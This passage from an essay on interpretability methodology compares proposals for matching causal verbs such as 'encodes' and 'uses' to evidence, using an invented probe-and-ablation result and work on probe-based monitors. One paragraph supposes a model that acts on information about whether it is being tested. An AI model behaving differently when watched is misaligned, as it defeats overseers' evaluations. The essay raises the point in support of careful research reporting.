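Haber and colleagues' study of 1,170 observational articles from 18 prominent journals supports much of this objection. "Associate" was the main linking word in 46 per cent of the abstracts, and "cause" in fewer than 1 per cent. Yet raters found moderate or strong causal implications in about half of the abstracts' main claims. About a third of the abstracts recommended some action, and in 44.5 per cent of those the recommendation implied more causation than the finding did. "Associate" was also the most common linking word in a smaller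 sample of randomised trials, where authors could have used causal verbs, so readers can't infer from "associate" that a study lacks causal evidence.

Olarte Parra, Bertizzolo and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies*, give an example of how editing can make a paper less clear. They compared submitted and published versions of articles in *The BMJ*, another medical journal. The stated aim of one submission was to evaluate the "impact" of an intervention. The published abstract used "association" instead, which hid the purpose of the analysis, because the methods were still meant to isolate a causal effect. Among 60 observational papers, 12 had abstracts that mixed causal and non-causal language, often by stating the aim as an association and the conclusion as a causal effect.

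The best argument for restricting verbs is Isch and colleagues' experiment, in which rewriting the abstracts removed causal claims from many readers' summaries. But restricting verbs has a drawback when the researchers are asking a causal question. Haber and colleagues recommend stating that question openly and then judging whether the design and assumptions are enough to answer it, instead of restricting individual words.

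A similar proposal in JAMA, *Causal Inference About the Effects of Interventions From Observational Studies* (Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo, 2024), argues that causal interpretations of well-conducted observational studies may be possible when strong assumptions hold. EASE (2024), an association of science editors, summarises the framework as focusing on explicit assumptions and transparent reporting. Later JAMA guidance, *Causal Language for Studies*, also counts observational data analysed with suitable methods as a way to investigate causes, so under this approach the type of study no longer determines the choice of verb.

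### What carries over to interpretability

None of these experiments tested sentences about neural networks. Favela and Machery's survey used vocabulary closer to that of interpretability papers, but it measured which descriptions of brain activity participants accepted, not what they would infer from them. Applying any of these results to interpretability papers therefore requires extrapolation.

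The euphemism objection also applies to interpretability. Epidemiologists often can't run the decisive experiment, because they aren't allowed to assign people to smoke for 20 years, but interpretability researchers who have a model's weights can usually follow a probe with an ablation or a patch. They therefore have less excuse for a vague verb such as "encodes" when they suspect that the model uses the information and could test it. Researchers who can only send prompts to a company's model are in a position more like the epidemiologist's.

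A rule that allowed causal verbs only after an intervention would still not be enough. It would permit "layer 17 stores this fact" after a successful edit, even though the edit can't support that claim. It might also lead authors who had only run a probe to replace "uses" with "encodes", which some readers would take to mean the same thing. Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo's emphasis on assumptions suits interpretability better, because interventions on models are easy to carry out and often hard to interpret.

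It would also be useful to compare findings with recommendations in interpretability papers, as Haber and colleagues did. Suppose a paper reports that a probe can decode harmful intent from a model's activations. The paper can reasonably recommend testing the probe as a monitor, since a monitor only has to predict harmful intent. But if it recommends deleting the probe's direction to make the model safer, it relies on a causal claim, however cautiously it words the finding.

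A verb's effect probably varies with the audience. Specialists can check which method a paper used, but the psychologists' ratings suggest that research training doesn't guarantee a careful reading. Journalists and policymakers are more likely to rely on a summary. AI companies often announce interpretability results in their own blog posts, which serve much the same purpose as university press releases. If the pattern from health news holds, strong wording in those posts will often reach the news. Policy documents that cite interpretability papers could strengthen claims, as the diabetes guidelines did.

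Many people will also read a summary by a language model. Isch and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the abstracts they had rewritten in associational language, and 89.8 per cent of its summaries still contained causal claims. Asking five models for caution lowered their average rate for a set of articles to 5 per cent. Asking for plain language raised the rate of unhedged causal claims above that in the abstracts.

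Researchers could test the verbs used in interpretability papers in the same way. They could give people versions of an abstract about subject-verb agreement that differ only in whether the key sentence says "is decodable from", "encodes" or "uses", and ask whether deleting the information would change which verb form the model chooses. If people gave the same answers for "encodes" and "uses", authors could not rely on "encodes" to signal weaker evidence. The health experiments suggest that readers will miss some of these distinctions, but we can't tell from those experiments which ones.

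## Would a graded vocabulary help, and what would it look like?

Since readers may not distinguish "encodes" from "uses", authors could agree on a few terms and the minimum evidence each one requires. Several groups have proposed rules with roughly this aim. Some restrict verbs, some require authors to state their assumptions, and some grade the evidence without regulating the wording.

An invented result makes the proposals easier to compare. A researcher trains a linear probe on layer 8 of a language model, and it predicts the subject's grammatical number correctly in 92 per cent of 500 new sentences. Half the sentences have singular subjects, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The model chooses the right verb form in 95 per cent of the sentences. When the researcher deletes the probe's direction from the activations at layer 8, the model's accuracy falls to 70 per cent. Deleting a random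 direction lowers it only to 93 per cent. The researcher wants to write that the model uses the subject's number at layer 8 to choose the verb form.

### Rules about verbs

Joshi and colleagues end their paper with a seven-item checklist. Authors using it write down the quantity they measured, the level of the causal ladder that their method reaches, and the level that their claim needs. If the claim needs a higher level than the method reaches, they run a stronger experiment or choose a weaker verb. The last three items are the alternatives they haven't ruled out, the variations they tried (such as other prompt templates or ablation methods), and the setting beyond which the result may not hold.

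In the example, the probe reaches the first level and the deletion reaches the second, so the researcher could write that "deleting this direction changes the choice of verb on these sentences". They would have to mention under alternatives that the deletion may also damage information about which noun is the subject. They would have nothing to report under variations, since they tried one set of sentences and one kind of deletion. They could not write "the model uses number to choose the verb", because the codebook from the same paper puts "uses" on the third level.

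Joshi and colleagues also praise wording they consider well matched to the evidence, such as "SAEs struggle to reach baseline" in an evaluation of SAEs and "probes may be promising" in a paper on monitoring a deployed model. The subject of both phrases is the method, not the model. Authors may find it easier to learn to write about the method than to learn a graded set of verbs. "Deleting the direction lowers accuracy" reports what happened in the experiment, while "the direction controls agreement" is a theory about the network. But researchers who want to explain networks can't write only about their methods.

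*The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, a page on the Mechanistic Validity site, sorts claims into three levels borrowed from the neuroscientist David Marr: the parts involved, the procedure they carry out, and the problem it solves. Under this scheme, authors declare the level of each main claim before collecting the evidence and check every sentence against it afterwards. The page describes how authors drift to higher levels without noticing. For example, a patching experiment produces a list of heads, the authors call them "name movers", and a paragraph later they write that the model "computes indirect object identification". The name adds a claim about the procedure and the later phrase adds one about the problem, without any further experiment.

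By these rules, the invented result supports "this direction is causally involved in agreement" but not "this direction encodes number", because an ablation tests whether the model depends on something, not what that thing represents. The page also recommends reporting how many of the tested cases a description covers. Its example is an attention head whose "main role", according to its discoverers, is to suppress copying. Their description covers 76.9 per cent of the head's effect on the tested text, leaving almost a quarter undescribed. A similar check is useful for the probe. The model is right in 95 per cent of the sentences and the probe in 92, so in at least 3 per cent the model chooses the right verb although the probe gets the number wrong. In those sentences, the model must have some other source of information.

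### Rules about assumptions

Lin and Liu would let the researcher write "uses", on condition that the paper states what has to be true for the word to be right. Their rule has five parts:

1. The abstract states whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, the abstract names the strategy that supports it.
3. A numbered section lists the assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
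4. For each core assumption, the authors test it, work out how the conclusions would change if it were false, or name a finding that would count against it.
5. The authors discuss what would remain of the conclusions if key assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu list three typical assumptions behind probing combined with ablation: that the information sits in a small part of the activation space, that the ablation removes all of it, and that the behaviour changes because that information is lost rather than because something else is.

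The invented result is a reason to doubt the second assumption. Accuracy fell by 25 of the 45 percentage points that separated it from guessing, so the model still gets information about number from somewhere. The researcher could train a new probe on the edited activations. If the probe still predicted number with 85 per cent accuracy, the deletion was incomplete. If it did no better than guessing, the remaining information probably reaches the verb by a route that avoids layer 8 at this position. Readers would learn more from either result than from a choice between "uses" and "affects".

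The fourth part of the rule is weak because a paper can satisfy it by naming a finding that would count against an assumption, without looking for that finding. This makes the rule easy to follow, but two papers could both comply when only one has tested its assumptions.

Lin and Liu's own worked example also assumes more than it needs to. Their rewrite of the study of the Mary and John task assumes that the circuit "exhausts" the pathways for the task, but only the phrase "the circuit" requires this. Authors who copy a standard list of assumptions may therefore take on some that their claims don't need, and reviewers may then fault them for not defending these.

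### Grades for the evidence

Medical researchers often grade a body of evidence instead of policing verbs. Under a system called GRADE, evidence about a treatment is of high, moderate, low or very low certainty, and reviewers lower the grade for specific reasons, such as inconsistent results or imprecise estimates. *Verdicts*, another page on the Mechanistic Validity site, cites GRADE as one of its models. The page carries no author's name, and its five tiers are a proposal, not an agreed standard:

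| Tier | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A clearly defined claim, a testable prediction and at least one measurement |
| Causally suggestive | Removing the mechanism does more harm than removing a random set of the same size, and the effect is large enough to matter |
| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism alone reproduces the behaviour, removing it harms other behaviours much less, and the result holds up when researchers vary the prompts, the ablation method or the random seed |
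| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions find the same mechanism, which also appears with new prompts or in a model of another size |
| Validated (within scope) | Researchers know what every component does, and the account has correctly predicted a new result, all within a stated scope |

A claim can also receive one of two verdicts outside the tiers: "underdetermined" if rival accounts fit the evidence equally well, or "disconfirmed" if the evidence contradicts it.

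The page's example of the lowest tier is almost the same probe result, with 90 per cent accuracy for syntactic number at layer 8. The deletion and its random control would raise the invented claim to "causally suggestive". A full verdict also includes the strongest and weakest evidence, the next experiment and the scope. Here the weakest point is specificity, since the researcher didn't test whether the deletion harms other abilities, such as choosing the right tense. Readers would probably learn more from that remark than from the label "causally suggestive".

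To reach a tier, a claim must meet all of that tier's requirements. One requirement for the third tier is a comparison with a published figure for the same task and model. Read literally, this requirement would prevent claims from the first study of a new model from rising above "causally suggestive", however good the experiments were.

Lamsiyah and colleagues avoid a single ladder. They separate four kinds of claim about SAE features and describe weak, moderate and stronger evidence for each:

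| Claim | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What the feature responds to | The label predicts activity on new passages | It also works on near misses and tells the feature apart from similar ones |
| What the feature can predict | Good results on new data, compared with a baseline | It also generalises, with checks for confounding and leaked data |
| What the feature does in the model | A targeted change has the predicted effect | Researchers also change the meaning in a controlled way and test other pathways |
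| Whether the feature can steer the model | Improvement over a baseline, with side effects measured | The comparison is with the best alternative methods, and the effect is robust and lasting |

The scheme applies to a probe's direction with little change. The invented result is moderate evidence that the direction has a role in agreement. The evidence that it predicts number is slightly weaker, because the researcher tested the probe on new sentences but didn't compare it with a baseline. One result can therefore get two grades, which is an advantage over the tiers. Lamsiyah and colleagues insist that the grades apply to claims, not papers.

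Lan and colleagues focus more on what happens to a claim after publication. They propose a public website where researchers would keep reviewing claims and add replications, negative results and corrections too small for a paper of their own. Such information exists now but is hard to find. They mention a forum comment reporting that the circuit for the Mary and John task did worse under causal scrubbing than its published score suggested. The site would link each claim to the plots and assumptions it depends on. If someone refuted an assumption, software could lower the grades of the claims that rest on it and alert the people following them. The grades would be optional suggestions and would apply only to claims, not to whole papers.

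The invented claim assumes that the random direction is a fair comparison, which a reviewer might easily challenge. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random direction carries on average 1/768 of the variation in the activations, and the probe's direction may carry far more, so deleting the random direction may do little harm simply because it removes so little. A better control would be a direction for another property, such as tense, with about as much variation as the one for number. If deleting that direction also lowered agreement to about 70 per cent, the claim about number would lose most of its support.

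### One result, five sentences

Each proposal would lead to a different sentence about the invented result:

| Proposal | A sentence it would permit |
|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | "Deleting this direction at layer 8 changes the choice of verb on these sentences" |
| Lin and Liu | "The model uses number along this direction, assuming that the deletion removes number and nothing else" |
| *Verdicts* | "The claim that this direction supports agreement is causally suggestive; its specificity is untested" |
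| Lamsiyah and colleagues | "There is moderate evidence that this direction has a role in agreement" |
| Lan and colleagues | Any of these, with links to the results and assumptions behind it |

The sharpest disagreement is over "uses". Joshi and colleagues would rule the word out for describing an ablation result, while Lin and Liu would accept it if the assumptions behind it are stated. Lin and Liu's version is more informative in a full paper, but people quoting the sentence are likely to leave out the assumptions, so the more cautious verb seems safer in an abstract.

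They also disagree about "encodes". The probe would justify the word under Joshi and colleagues' checklist but not under their codebook, and *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* would reject the ablation as evidence for it. Using "encodes" here can't satisfy all three, so the simplest solution is to write "number is decodable from layer 8", which all three would accept.

The random direction meets the standard in *Verdicts*, which requires a control of the same size. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend controls matched in magnitude, and the random direction may not be. This disagreement matters more than the one about verbs because it affects whether the experiment supports any causal claim about number.

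Under each proposal, the researcher could report the intervention, its effect and its control, but could not call this "the mechanism for agreement" based on this evidence.

A shared vocabulary could have just three terms. "Is decodable from" would require a probe tested on new sentences, and "affects" would require an intervention with a fair control. "Uses number" would require changing number in a specific way and getting the predicted result. In the example, the researcher could move each activation to the opposite side of the direction, so that plural subjects look singular. If the model relies on number there, accuracy should fall well below 70 per cent. A figure below 50 would be especially convincing, because general damage pushes accuracy towards chance but rarely below it. If people read about networks as they read health headlines, three terms would also suit them better than five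 or seven.

### Reporting uncertainty instead of choosing a word

Statisticians might object that any verb is too crude to describe this 25-point drop in accuracy. A paper could report the drop with its uncertainty and avoid the argument over the word "uses".

Asiaee offers a method for doing so, called Certified Interventional Fidelity. Researchers state which inputs and which interventions the claim covers, give each test a score between 0 and 1, and report a range for the average score. If they fix the number of tests n in advance, the average lies within

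± √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For 500 sentences and a probability of 95 per cent (δ = 0.05), the margin is 6.1 percentage points. Accuracy without the probe's direction is then between 64 and 76 per cent, and accuracy without the random direction between 87 and 99. With only 100 sentences the margin would be 13.6 points and the two ranges would overlap.

The formula is valid only if the researcher didn't stop testing because the results so far looked good. Asiaee provides ranges that remain valid however often the researcher checks the results. With the simplest version, the margin for 500 sentences grows to 12.9 points, and the ranges overlap again. A refined version adapts to how much the scores vary and usually needs far fewer tests. In an experiment on the Mary and John task with 2,000 tests, it reduced the margin from about 7 points to about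 0.5.

Researchers can also correct for how they chose their tests. If they try the probe's direction at 12 layers and report only the best result, they can divide δ by 12, which widens the margin for a fixed set of 500 sentences from 6.1 to 7.9 points. If they test difficult sentences twice as often as planned to look for failures, they can count each of those sentences half as much. Otherwise the average would be for a harder set of sentences than the one in the claim.

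A narrow range doesn't make an explanation right, as two of Asiaee's results illustrate. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, one compressed version matched the original in 98.4 per cent of tests when the researcher swapped each retained unit with a probability of 0.1. At a probability of 0.5, it matched in only 55.9 per cent. Calling the compressed version "faithful" therefore means little without the swap probability. In the Mary and John task, five circuits of between 3 and 13 heads all recovered 96 to 97 per cent of the model's normal behaviour. The method could certify that each recovered over 90 per cent, but couldn't determine which one should be called the circuit. Asiaee acknowledges this limit, describing the method as a solution to estimation, not identification.

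*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* goes further and treats the explanation itself as the thing to estimate. An explanation is a simple model that should answer questions about the network correctly, including questions about what happens after an intervention. Its error is

error(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where e is the explanation and D measures how far apart two answers are. Authors say which questions they asked, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured D. They then report the error that remains even for the best explanation.

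This works well on the invented result, in which the model is 70 per cent accurate without the probe's direction. Accuracy should have fallen to 50 per cent if the model got all its information about number from that direction, and stayed at about 95 if the direction played no part. The result is 20 points from the first prediction and 25 from the second. Neither "the model relies on this direction" nor "the direction is irrelevant" fits well, and a simple choice of verb would have hidden that.

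The paper recommends comparing results with those from untrained networks, which applies here too. In its example, a simple probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the activations of a BERT model with random weights. For the invented probe, accuracy on an untrained copy of the model would therefore be a better baseline than 50 per cent.

The same reasoning exposes a weakness in the control for the deletion. If B random comparisons all show smaller effects than the real one, the lowest possible p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme by chance) is

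1 / (B + 1)

If the tested direction were no different from a random one, it would still have a 0.5 chance of showing the larger effect in a comparison with a single random direction. The size of the gap between 70 and 93 per cent doesn't change that. With 20 random directions, the chance that the tested direction would show the largest effect falls to just under 0.05. Testing 19 more directions takes little compute, since it requires no retraining, and would strengthen the result more than any change of wording. The random directions would still have to be fair comparisons, since 20 directions along which the activations barely vary are no better than one.

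Statistics can't replace careful wording, however. The paper lists four ways in which an interpretability result can go wrong: chance variation, a best explanation that still fits poorly, several explanations that fit equally well, and a mismatch between what researchers measured and what they claim. A larger sample helps only with chance variation. Rules about verbs address the mismatch between measurement and claim.

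### Convention, routine and a young field

Researchers may reply that "encodes" and "the circuit" are conventions that specialists understand. Joshi and colleagues partly agree, tracing functional verbs and definite articles to neuroscience and engineering, where they often just name things. But they also note that one paper in their sample describes facts as "stored" in one place and uses the more modest "mediates" in another, so the modest word was evidently available. The defence is reasonable within a small group that shares a codebook, but weak for the field as a whole, since neither surveyed neuroscientists nor the pilot study's own coders agreed on how to read such verbs.

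A more practical worry is that checklists would become routine, with authors ticking "interventional", pasting in a paragraph of assumptions and carrying on as before. Lin and Liu acknowledge that this could happen and want guidance to help reviewers tell real assumptions from perfunctory ones. But they also supply templates for authors to copy, which makes perfunctory answers easier. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and they want guidelines to be one consideration among many. *Verdicts* recounts a precedent from medicine. In 1965 the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill set out nine considerations for judging causes, which he didn't mean as a checklist.

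An item such as "we considered alternative explanations" can be ticked without doing the work, so the best protection is probably to ask for things that are hard to fake, such as accuracy after deleting each of 20 matched directions. Those figures require an experiment, and readers can see at once if they are missing.

Others think the field is too young for standards, or changes so fast that any standard would soon be out of date. Lan and colleagues answer that general methods such as patching and steering are likely to last, much as good programming habits have outlived particular software tools. They also argue that early drafts would expose disagreements while there is still time to settle them. This is convincing for rules about what to report, but less so for a fixed list of verbs, given the disagreement over "encodes". Lin and Liu reply that they ask only for assumptions that a paper's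 methods already require, so authors don't have to adopt a particular theory of causation.

Standards might also discourage exploration, and most of the proposals account for this risk. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work that aims to find hypotheses rather than test them, and Joshi and colleagues say their checklist shouldn't raise barriers to publication. The exemption only works if the abstract of an exploratory paper labels the work as exploratory.

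### If it works, does the mechanism matter?

A deeper objection is that interpretability should be useful, and that arguments about what a network "really" represents are a distraction. According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and colleagues took this position in 2025 and called it pragmatic interpretability. They want researchers to choose test tasks where success would bring them closer to an important goal, and to judge methods by the results. On this view, a high score for an SAE's labels matters little if the SAE has no practical use.

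Joshi and colleagues reply that a test task is informative only if success on it carries over to the real goal. A probe may do well because of some feature of the test prompts and then fail on other prompts, as SAE probes have done. They conclude that researchers still need evidence that rules out such alternatives, which is a question of identification. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a test of usefulness can also produce false discoveries if it has no baseline and no measure of uncertainty. Lan and colleagues point out that someone still has to define what it means for a method to work well.

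These replies justify careful testing, but they don't show that every useful method needs a correct account of the mechanism. An engineer can test a monitor on many unfamiliar kinds of prompt without knowing why it works. An explanation might help predict where the monitor will fail, but wide testing can also find this out, often more quickly.

The pragmatic approach may reduce overclaiming. "This probe detected 95 per cent of harmful requests in new conversations" is a strong and useful claim without the words "encodes" or "represents". The pilot study's low rate of overclaims in applied papers is consistent with this. The mechanism still matters when an author explains why the probe works.

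### The risk of claiming too little

Rules against strong verbs can also make papers too cautious. In 2022, the language researcher Samuel Bowman warned that colleagues who disliked hype were underclaiming, such as by citing the failures of older systems as if they applied to the best current ones. He feared that this would damage researchers' credibility and leave people unprepared for more capable systems. His warning applies to interpretability too.

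If the researcher in the example reported only that "number is associated with activity at layer 8", the sentence would be true but would leave out the most important experiment. This kind of understatement does more harm when the finding concerns safety. Suppose ablations showed that a model uses information about whether someone is testing it to decide how to behave. If a paper described this information only as "decodable", readers would not learn that the model acts on it, which is the reason for concern.

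The pilot study's scoring ignores such understatement. The tiers in *Verdicts* may also understate claims, because a claim's weakest kind of evidence limits its grade. That rule prevents one impressive experiment from offsetting a serious flaw, but it also gives the same label to a claim supported by a single ablation and to one that lacks only a minor item for the next tier. To discourage understatement as well as overstatement, a graded vocabulary would have to specify when authors should use the stronger verb, as well as when they may.

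### From proposal to practice

These schemes are still proposals. Lin and Liu recommend that the main machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, add their rule to the checklists that authors already complete. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their website would depend on active users, whom they had not yet recruited. They write that interpretability has no widely accepted and consistently enforced system for auditing its findings. Regulators don't supply one either. According to Lan and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act requires certain systems to be transparent enough for those who deploy them to interpret the output, but it doesn't prescribe how to achieve this.

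Other fields have agreed on such rules. Lan and colleagues point to a standard for reporting experiments on gene activity. It lists the minimum information that other researchers need to interpret and repeat the work, but doesn't restrict which verbs authors use. An interpretability version could start with the ablation method, the control, the prompts and the number of tests, since the proposals already largely agree on these.
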